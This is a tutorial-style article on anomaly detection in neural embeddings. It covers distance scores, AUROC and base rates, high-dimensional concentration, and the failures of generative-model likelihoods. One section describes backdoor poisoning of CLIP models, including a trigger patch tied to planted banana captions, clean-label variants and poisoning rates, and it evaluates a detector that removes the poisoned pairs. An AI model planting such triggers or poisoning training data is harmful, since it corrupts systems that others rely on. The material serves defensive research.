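# Anomaly detection in learned representations of images and text

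## What does it mean to look for anomalies in a learned representation?

Anomaly detection is the search for examples that differ from most of a collection, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones, a cracked part on a production line, or a photo of a dog in a folder of cat photos. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They use "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" interchangeably because the methods for finding them are essentially the same, though some writers distinguish between the terms.

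Formally, suppose normal examples follow a probability density $p^+$, which is high where normal examples are common and low where they are rare. The anomalies are the points $x$ with $p^+(x) \le \tau$, for some small cutoff $\tau$. Nobody knows $p^+$ for photographs or emails, so practical methods estimate it from examples or replace it with something easier to compute, often a distance. This works only if normal examples fall in a small part of the space, a condition Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption.

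Whether similar inputs crowd together depends on which numbers describe them. The raw features of an image are its pixel values, and those of a text are its sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A trained neural network turns the same input into a different list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. If the training went well, inputs with similar content get similar lists. Looking for anomalies in a learned representation means running an anomaly detector on these lists instead of on the raw features, which usually works much better.

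### From input to alarm

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) use a ResNet, a standard image-classification network, that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crop the central 224 by 224, and feed the crop to the network. They ignore the category that the network predicts and keep the vector it computes just before that prediction. This vector has 2,048 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the crop, which has three colour values for each pixel. They store the vectors for a reference collection of images. The anomaly score of a new image is the distance from its vector to the nearest stored ones, and the image counts as anomalous if its score exceeds a chosen threshold.

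The network here is called the encoder, and it is frozen, meaning it gets no further training on the images under inspection. The detector is the rule that turns vectors into scores.

The vector is taken from just before the classifier's last layer, which computes one score per category as a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to arrange images so that a weighted sum can tell the categories apart. The vector also contains information missing from the final scores, including features that matter for images of other kinds, because the scores record only how an image divides among the categories the network knows. In a ResNet, this vector comes from a pooling layer, which averages a grid of local measurements over the whole image, so an object's position matters less.

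Transformers, the other common design, need a slightly different recipe. An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and carries along one extra vector for the picture as a whole. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use that vector for DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. A language model has no such summary ready to hand. It computes one vector, a hidden state, for each token, so a twelve-token sentence yields twelve vectors and a page yields hundreds. Barkley and colleagues average them:

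$$z = \frac{1}{T}\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, excluding the padding added to short texts, and $h_1$ to $h_T$ are their hidden states. For Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, the average is a vector of 2,560 numbers, whatever the length of the text. Each hidden state depends on the tokens around or before it, so the average captures more than a bag of words would.

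The last step is to set the threshold, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a simple way to do it. The user picks a tolerable rate of false alarms, $\alpha$. The program finds the distance from each of the $n$ reference examples to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, sorts these distances in ascending order, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 reference images and $\alpha$ at 1%, the threshold is the 9,900th distance. About one in a hundred new normal images will exceed it, provided that they come from the same source as the reference images. Raising $\alpha$ catches more anomalies but also produces more false alarms, and which error is worse depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example where a missed anomaly is harmful, and continuous monitoring as one where false alarms accumulate.

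### What the detector has to compare with

The procedure above needs a reference collection, and much depends on how far anyone can trust it.

In the easiest setting, a clean reference set is available. For example, a factory might have five thousand photographs of defect-free parts and want to know whether the next part looks like them. Many papers, including one by Bergman and colleagues, call this "semi-supervised" detection. Ruff and colleagues find the term confusing and reserve it for data in which a few examples are labeled "normal" or "anomalous". They also note that reference data is rather rarely checked in full with confidence.

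More often the data contain a few unknown anomalies. Ruff and colleagues write the source of such data as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^+ + \eta\,P^-$$

where $P^+$ produces normal examples, $P^-$ produces anomalies, and $\eta$ is the contamination rate. Contamination does harm because an anomaly in the reference set makes the next anomaly of the same kind look ordinary. Bergman and colleagues deal with it bluntly. They score every image against the rest of the collection, throw away the half with the highest scores, and treat the remainder as clean. Throwing away half the data sounds wasteful, but their detector still performed well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with only ten reference images, so it could spare them.

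In another case, a developer has collected labelled images from the web and worries that somebody has poisoned the training set by planting some of them. There is no separate reference set, so each example has to be compared with others that may also be planted. The labels help, because a detector can compare an image labelled "cat" with only the other images labelled "cat". The developer can also train the encoder on the suspect data, hoping that what the planted examples teach the network will show up in their vectors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, using CLIP, a type of model that learns to place images and their captions in one shared space. They assume that the defender controls the training but does not know how many examples are bad, what they have in common, or what the attacker wants.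 The goal is to delete the bad examples and train again.

According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cleaning a training set relies on the premise that poisoned samples "are typically different than regular training samples". This premise can fail because, unlike a cracked part on a production line, a poisoned image is planted deliberately, and the person who planted it may have tried to make it look ordinary.

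### Poisoned, altered and unfamiliar inputs

Poisoning means interfering with a model's training, most often by planting or altering some of the training examples. According to NIST, attackers around 2016 sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

A backdoor is narrower. It is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that stays hidden until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In one attack that Huang and colleagues reproduce, the trigger is a 16-by-16 patch of black and white pixels, and the planted captions all describe a banana. After training, the model treats any photograph with the patch as a photograph of a banana, and otherwise behaves as usual. One planted pair in every 10,000 was enough for the attack to succeed every time on a model with a ResNet image encoder. To use a backdoor,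 an attacker needs access to the training data and later to the inputs.

The captions in this banana attack are wrong, so a person who compared each image with its caption would notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping every caption correct. Huang and colleagues also test a clean-label version, in which the patch goes only onto images whose captions already mention a banana. Clean-label poisoning usually needs more planted examples, and theirs made up 0.07% of the data instead of 0.01%.

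Adversarial examples are inputs that someone alters slightly when a model is in use, rather than during training, so that a sound model makes errors on them. For example, a fraudster might blur the logo on a fake bank page to get it past an image-based phishing detector. NIST cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and had not used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

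An out-of-distribution (OOD) example, such as a chest X-ray sent to a dog-breed classifier, comes from a different source or category than the reference data. Such examples can occur without an attacker. NIST's glossary uses the term for data collected at a different time or under different conditions than the training data, but much of the research on detectors also includes new categories.

A detector measures how unusual a vector is, so it does not distinguish among these cases. An unusual vector may come from a harmless image, such as the X-ray, and a planted photograph of a banana with a correct caption may have a vector close to those of other banana photographs.

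### Three scoring rules

The rule that Bergman and colleagues use is the mean squared distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$d(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f \in N_k(y)} \lVert f - f_y \rVert^2$$

Here $f_y$ is the vector of the new input $y$, and $N_k(y)$ is the set of the $k$ reference vectors closest to $f_y$. If $k$ is 2 and the two nearest vectors lie at distances 1 and 2, the score is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$. Bergman and colleagues found that two neighbours worked about best in their image tests, though the choice of $k$ made little difference.

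Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every vector to length 1 and then use only the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. After scaling, the squared distance between two vectors equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the distance depends only on their directions. Nearest-neighbour rules like this one make no assumption about the overall shape of the data, but the program must keep all the reference vectors and, in the plain version, search through them for every new input.

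The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored vectors with two summaries, their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance of a vector $z$ is

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

In effect, this measures distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Take a cloud of points in two dimensions, centred on $(0,0)$, with variance 9 along the first axis, variance 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ are both 3 units from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $3^2/9 = 1$ and $3^2/0.25 = 36$. The standard deviation is 3 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so $(3,0)$ is one standard deviation from the centre, which is ordinary, and $(0,3)$ is six. If the cloud follows a normal distribution,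 about 61% of its points have a larger Mahalanobis distance than $(3,0)$, and only about 15 in a billion have a larger one than $(0,3)$.

Barkley and colleagues add 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma$ has no inverse if the data have zero variance in some direction. A more serious problem is that a single mean and covariance describe a single ellipse. Suppose half the reference points gather around $(-5,0)$ and half around $(5,0)$. The mean is $(0,0)$, where there are no data, yet a point there gets a score of zero, the lowest possible. The nearest-neighbour rule avoids this problem, as can a detector that uses class labels, when they exist, to give each class its own mean and then takes the smallest of the distances. Sun and colleagues object that even a mixture of such ellipses is a strong assumption about what a network has learned, and may not hold.

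Neighbour distances have a weakness of their own when some regions of the data are dense and others sparse. Suppose a collection has product photographs on white backgrounds, whose vectors lie about 0.1 apart, and street scenes, which vary far more and lie about 2 apart. A tampered product photograph at a distance of 0.5 from its neighbours is odd for a product photograph. Yet a perfectly ordinary street scene gets a higher distance score. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), which Huang and colleagues use, corrects for this with a ratio:

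$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $k\text{-dist}(q)$ is the distance from the point $q$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, and the sum runs over the $k$ nearest neighbours $o$ of $q$. The street scene scores about $2/2 = 1$, the value for a point as crowded as its surroundings. The tampered photograph scores about $0.5/0.1 = 5$.

The choice of $k$ matters more when the anomalies resemble one another. Fifty near-identical planted images form a small dense clump, so if $k$ is 16, each has sixteen close neighbours and looks normal. Huang and colleagues saw this when they raised the share of poisoned images to 10%. They score each image within a random batch of 2,048, which at that rate contains about 205 poisoned images. With $k$ at 16, SLOF ranked a poisoned image above a clean one in only 63% of pairs. With $k$ at 256, the neighbours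 had to include clean images, and the figure rose to 99.99%. At the much lower poisoning rates that an attacker can practically achieve in web-scale data, a $k$ of 16 was enough.

These rules can be used for any kind of anomaly. Research on backdoors has added others, such as the spectral score, which measures each vector along the direction in which the vectors of its class vary most.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

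At a fixed threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of anomalies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal examples it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but never lower them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC.

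The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example. If two anomalies score 9 and 4, and three normal examples score 1, 2 and 5, there are six pairs to compare. The first anomaly scores higher than all three normal examples and the second scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Papers often multiply the AUROC by 100, which would make this result 83.

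The AUROC is popular because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it can mislead because it doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are. If 100 of a million training examples are poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1% will flag 95 poisoned examples and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real. For even half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten thousand.

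This problem also arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that an intrusion detector is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to spot intrusions, because intrusions are so rare among the events it examines.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still flag many clean examples, as the experiments of Huang and colleagues show. They worked with about 2.3 million image–caption pairs. In the attack with the black and white patch and wrong captions, about 230 pairs were poisoned, and SLOF reached an AUROC of 0.9986. At the threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs, its false positive rate was 0.25%, so it flagged roughly 5,750 clean pairs, or 26 for every poisoned pair it caught. In the clean-label version, the AUROC was 0.971, less than 0.03 lower, but the false positive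 rate at the same level of detection was 11.23%, or about 258,000 clean pairs.

The clean-label result is useless to an analyst who has to open every flagged image, but it may be perfectly good for a developer who only wants a safe training set, because deleting clean examples from a large collection does little harm. Huang and colleagues used a close relative of SLOF to find the most anomalous tenth of the data, deleted it, and retrained the model. The clean-label attack worked 95% of the time before the deletion and never after it, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 17.1% to 16.7%. Judging by their detection figures, more than 80 of the roughly 1,600 planted pairs must have survived the deletion, which was too few to teach the model the trigger.

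## Why do outlier detectors do badly on raw pixels and word counts?

A detector can also run on raw features, without an encoder. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers. A text can be represented as a vector by counting how often each word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in it. The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis rules apply to such vectors unchanged, but they usually perform badly for three reasons. Distances between points with many coordinates become almost equal, coordinates unrelated to the anomaly add noise that hides it, and two inputs with the same content can have very different pixels or words.

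### Distances become almost equal

Take two random points with $d$ coordinates, where every coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In each coordinate, the squared difference between the points has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up $d$ of these gives a squared distance with mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$, so its relative spread is

$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}$$

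The standard deviation of the squared distances between points is 100% of their mean for $d = 2$, 14% for $d = 100$, and about 2.6% for $d = 3{,}072$. The mean grows in proportion to $d$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so with enough coordinates all points are about equally far from each other.

The best-known theorem on this effect came in 1999 from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* Let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances from a query point to the nearest and farthest of $n$ data points. Divide the distance by its mean, and suppose that the variance of this ratio shrinks to zero as $d$ grows. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

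$$P\big(D_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big) \to 1$$

In the proof, each of the $n$ scaled distances converges to 1, so the smallest and the largest do too, and so does their ratio. The theorem holds even for some data in which every coordinate is correlated with every other.

The theorem concerns infinitely many dimensions, so Beyer and colleagues simulated a million uniformly distributed points to test whether it matters at a few dozen. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. That ratio fell by six orders of magnitude in ten dimensions, and was only four in twenty. Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim (2000) concluded in *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* that there is little point in speeding up neighbour search if the results are meaningless.

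Distances between photographs, though, concentrate less than the formula suggests. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) shows that such dependence between coordinates slows concentration. In one of the simulations by Beyer and colleagues, the points had up to 100 coordinates but all lay on a two-dimensional plane, and the contrast between near and far points stayed about as high as in ordinary two-dimensional data. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) mentions such low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, even though full concentration would reduce them to guessing.

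Concentration also can't explain why learned representations do better, because they have many coordinates too. The ResNet vector that Bergman and colleagues use has 2,048 numbers, so the formula gives a relative spread of 3.1%, only slightly more than the 2.6% for a CIFAR-10 image. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that when the contrast collapses, small perturbations can change which items a search returns. If a detector works well on 2,048 learned numbers and badly on 3,072 pixel values, the difference must come mostly from what the numbers measure.

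### Irrelevant coordinates hide the anomaly

Extra dimensions can even make an outlier easier to detect. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, drew 100,000 points from a normal distribution and added one outlier, two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate. With one coordinate, the outlier is hard to distinguish, since about one normal point in 22 lies at least as far from the mean. With 100 coordinates, its squared distance from the mean is 400, while that of ordinary points averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. The outlier is then easy to detect, even though distances concentrate as the theorem predicts.

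Zimek and colleagues then kept the number of coordinates at 100 and made the outlier deviate in only some of them. Its other values came from the same distribution as the rest of the data, and these ordinary values can mask the unusual ones. They conclude that concentration as such "is not the main problem".

Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, had already separated the two effects in an experiment. They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with up to 640 coordinates. In one version every coordinate carried information about the clusters, and in another only the first ten did and the rest were noise. The relative difference between near and far distances became very small in both. They then ranked all points by how many neighbours each shared with a given point, and measured how well the ranking put members of that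 point's cluster first. Most settings of this similarity measure gave excellent rankings when all 640 coordinates were informative, but when only ten were, the average AUROC stayed below 0.6, not far above guessing.

In *No Free Lunch*, Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) calculate how fast the signal disappears. In their model, normal examples have $d$ independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. Anomalies are the same except for a shift of $\Delta$ along one axis. The detector scores a point $x$ by its squared distance from the centre, $\lVert x \rVert^2$, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

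For a normal example, the score is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. It has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and for large $d$ it is itself roughly normal. A threshold of

$$t = d + y\sqrt{2d}$$

therefore gives about the same false positive rate whatever the value of $d$. Setting $y$ to 1.645 makes this rate 5%.

For an anomaly, the square of the shifted coordinate averages $1 + \Delta^2$ instead of 1. The score then has mean $d + \Delta^2$ and variance $2d + 4\Delta^2$. (The paper prints the mean as $2d + \Delta^2$ in two places, but its integrals use the correct value.) The share of anomalies above the threshold is approximately

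$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2 - y\sqrt{2d}}{\sqrt{2d + 4\Delta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. As $d$ grows, this approaches

$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\cdot\frac{e^{-y^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The anomaly raises the average score by $\Delta^2$ regardless of the number of coordinates $d$, but the random variation in the score grows as $\sqrt{2d}$. The detector's advantage over guessing therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

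Suppose the shift is three standard deviations and the false positive rate is 5%. With one coordinate, the detector catches about 85% of the anomalies. With ten it catches about half, and with 100 about 16%. With 3,072 it catches about 6%, compared with 5% for flagging points at random. Catching 85% with 3,072 coordinates would require a shift of about 15 standard deviations.

Using the Mahalanobis distance would not help, because the score in this model is already the squared Mahalanobis distance. Knowing the right axis would help, because a detector that used only that axis would catch 85% of the anomalies for any $d$. But it would miss every anomaly that lies along another axis. The "no free lunch" in the title refers to this tradeoff, in which a detector that covers more attributes is less sensitive to each.

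Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that real data are messier than the model, but they also show the effect in a small set of medical records. They trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients and tested whether it could pick out patients with diabetes, adding attributes from most to least relevant. Detection improved from one attribute to four, then got worse with each further attribute up to all eight, so even four unhelpful attributes can noticeably harm detection.

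*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) shows how large a real difference between neighbours' distances must be to survive noise. Suppose $x$ is truly closer to $y$ than to $z$, and independent noise then disturbs every coordinate of all three points. Whether $y$ still looks closer depends on how fast the gap between the two true squared distances, $\lVert x-z\rVert^2 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2$, grows with $d$. The chance that it does rises to 1 if the gap grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$, even when noise makes up most of the measured distance, but falls to one half if the gap grows more slowly. In the model of Reiss and colleagues, the shift contributes only a fixed $\Delta^2$, so it gets lost in the noise as $d$ grows.

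This matters for planted images, because a small trigger changes only a few coordinates. A 16-by-16 patch, like the one in the banana attack, covers about 0.5% of a 224-by-224 image. The other pixels vary between photographs with the lighting, the background and the object's position, and a raw distance adds up this variation along with the patch.

### Similar content, distant vectors

Even without noise, pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two pictures differ. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and neighbouring pixels in a 32-by-32 photograph typically differ by 0.05 in each colour channel. Moving the photograph one pixel to the left replaces nearly every value with its neighbour's, which gives a squared distance of about $3{,}072 \times 0.05^2 \approx 7.7$. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, for a squared distance of 3. The shift therefore produces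 more than twice the squared distance, even though nobody would notice it and the white pixel might be a backdoor trigger.

The trigger barely affects the image's distance from other images either. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 in each value, their squared distance is about 276. Changing one pixel can raise or lower this by at most 3, or about 1%, so a nearest-neighbour score will hardly change.

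Word counts have a similar problem. "The film was dull" and "This movie bored me" mean much the same but share no words, so their count vectors have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of zero. The similarity between "The film was dull" and "My train left early" is also zero, so the paraphrase is no closer to the original than the remark about trains. But "The film was superb" shares three of its four words with "The film was dull" and has a similarity of 0.75. Counts also ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical vectors.

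Concentration is probably less of a problem for texts than for images. A short text uses only a few of the thousands of words in a vocabulary, so nearly all its counts are zero, and *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* finds that distances keep more contrast when vectors have fewer non-zero entries. But this contrast comes from texts using different words, and a trigger word added to a 200-word review changes only one count by one, far less than a harmless rewording would. Giving rare words more weight can make an unusual trigger stand out, but it also makes surnames and spelling mistakes stand out.

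### House numbers that look too normal

Distance is only a stand-in for the density $p^+$ in the definition of an anomaly. A large neural network might instead learn the density of images directly from their pixels, and a detector could then flag images with low density. Researchers had high hopes for this idea because generative models of the late 2010s could produce convincing pictures.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that can compute an exact density for any image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Unexpectedly, the model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of photographs it had been trained on.

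They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would therefore pass the house numbers and flag the CIFAR-10 images.

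The same result appeared with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on small pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

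Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by simple statistics of the pixels. Consider a standard normal distribution in one dimension. Its log density at $x$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, so for data centred on zero the average log density is minus half their variance, plus the constant. Data that huddle around the centre thus score higher than samples from the distribution itself. For images, let $p^*$ be the source of the training data, $q$ another source with the same mean $x_0$, and $p$ the density that the model has learned. Then

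$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images from the source named in the subscript, the two $\Sigma$s are the covariance matrices, and $\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)$ describes how the log density curves at the mean. If it curves downwards and $q$ has the smaller variance, the right-hand side is positive.

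The house-number images in SVHN fit this description. Their average pixel values are close to those of CIFAR-10, but they vary less. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If this account is right, fading any image towards grey should also raise its likelihood, and in their tests it did. The formula is only an approximation near the mean, and they could work out its sign only for a restricted version of Glow. That version assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers, as predicted.

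### Typical images and likely images

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed another way to look at the problem in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In high dimensions, a distribution usually produces points away from where its density is highest. With 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ from it, give or take 1 or 2. This happens because the shell has so much more volume than the region near the centre that it more than makes up for its lower density.

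The shell is an example of a typical set. For a single point, the typical set of a distribution $p$ contains every $x$ for which

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(p)\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over samples from $p$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. On this view an image can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The models' own behaviour fits. The clothing model gave an all-black image a higher density than any other input tested, but never produced one, and the CIFAR-10 model never produced anything like a house number.

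The resulting test averages $-\log p$ over a batch of $M$ images and measures how far this average is, in either direction, from the average for the training data. To set the threshold, the test draws many batches of $M$ held-out normal images and finds the deviation that 99% of the batches stay below.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all of the ten-image batches. It flagged about 1% of normal batches. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well, at 44% and 100%, so most of the gain seems to come from treating high likelihoods as suspicious as well as low ones.

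The test failed on some pairs of datasets. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, a similar set with more categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of the CIFAR images overlapped those of the faces almost perfectly, so no threshold could separate them. The test also needs batches, which is a serious limitation when looking for poisoned data. If one training example in 10,000 is planted, a batch of ten will hardly ever contain two planted examples.

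*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) gives a simpler explanation for the house numbers, and it also shows where the typicality test can go wrong. For images from any source $q$, the average log likelihood splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) - H(q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ measures how much $q$ differs from the model $p$, which is what a detector needs. The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on how varied the images from $q$ are. A source of plain, repetitive images can differ greatly from the training data and still get a high likelihood because its entropy is low.

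The typicality test compares the sum $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) + H(q)$ with the training data's average negative log-likelihood. If a foreign source's extra divergence offsets its lower entropy, the two values match and the test fails to detect it. Comparing likelihoods from two models avoids this because $H(q)$ is the same for both and cancels on average, but it requires choosing a second model that makes the comparison useful.

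*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes the criticism of the typical-set idea but reports that a related score does better on several benchmarks. This score uses the gradient of the log likelihood, which measures how steeply the log likelihood changes as the pixels change. For a standard normal distribution, the gradient's length equals the distance from the centre, so it is near zero at the peak and about 55 in the shell, which makes them easy to tell apart.

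Even a perfect density model would not settle which points are outliers, because density depends on how the data are described. Suppose waiting times $x$, in minutes, have the density $e^{-x}$. The shortest waits are then the most normal, and a wait of 0.01 minutes has 99% of the maximum density. If we record the logarithm of each wait instead, the density becomes $xe^{-x}$, which peaks at one minute, and the wait of 0.01 minutes drops to under 3% of the maximum. Taking the logarithm loses no information, but it turns one of the most normal values into an outlier. Pixels are likewise only one way to describe a picture, and cameras and screens use them for reasons unrelated to finding anomalies.

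## How much does detection improve when images are first passed through a trained network?

Passing images through a trained network can greatly improve detection, because distances between the network's vectors depend more on content than distances between raw pixels do. In the most common test, one CIFAR-10 category counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. A standard detector averages an AUROC of 62 on raw pixels, where guessing would give 50. A nearest-neighbour detector averages 92.5 on vectors from a network trained to classify other photographs. The gain is small or negative on pictures of digits and clothing, which are centred on plain backgrounds.

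### How training changes the distances

A network that classifies photographs has to give the same answer for a cat on a sofa and a cat in a garden. Training therefore suppresses differences in background, lighting and position, which moves the vectors of different cat photographs closer together. It also increases the differences between cats and dogs, because the last layer uses them to tell the categories apart. As a result, the distance between vectors, which a nearest-neighbour rule measures, reflects differences in the content of the images.

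Self-supervised training uses no labels. In its contrastive form, the program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by shifting or rescaling it. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, give the loss for copy $i$, whose partner is copy $j$, as

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

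Here $z_i$ is the vector that the network computes for copy $i$, sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including the partner. For example, a batch of two photographs has four copies. With $\tau$ = 0.5, if a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to both copies of the other photograph, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are 0.9, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Training therefore moves the vectors for copies of the same photograph closer together and those for different photographs further apart.

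The alterations determine which variation disappears. After training on shifted copies, for example, moving a photograph by one pixel should barely affect its vector.

Only training with labels directly pulls two different cat photographs together. Without labels, the contrastive loss pushes them apart, as it does any two images. They still tend to end up near each other, probably because the features that distinguish one cat from a batch of cars and ships are also found in other cats, but the resulting groups are looser than those formed with labels. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes categories as concentrated after training with labels and scattered after training without them.

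Training the network with labels can also make detection worse. Xiao and colleagues argue that a classifier mainly keeps information related to its own labels, which may be useless for spotting outliers among other kinds of image. They compared two ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one without, using the Mahalanobis distance to detect anomalies. On one-class CIFAR-10, the encoder trained with labels averaged 86.2 and the one trained without them averaged 93.8. With photographs of dogs as normal and a separate collection of pets as anomalies, the figures were 72.4 and 94.5, respectively.

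Some methods of training without labels produce representations in which distances between images are poorly suited to detecting anomalies. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, which requires local detail such as colour and texture. In *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) ran the same nearest-neighbour detector on a masked autoencoder and on DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3. On one-class CIFAR-10, the masked autoencoder scored 78.1 and DINO scored 97.1. The nearest neighbours found with the masked autoencoder often matched an image in colour but not in content.

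However, no training task suits every anomaly. Reiss and colleagues imagine two companies that look for anomalies in footage of cars, one to find new car models and the other to find unusual driving. A vector that omits driving behaviour suits the first company but is useless to the second, and the program cannot determine from the normal images which kind of anomaly it should detect.

### The same detector on pixels and embeddings

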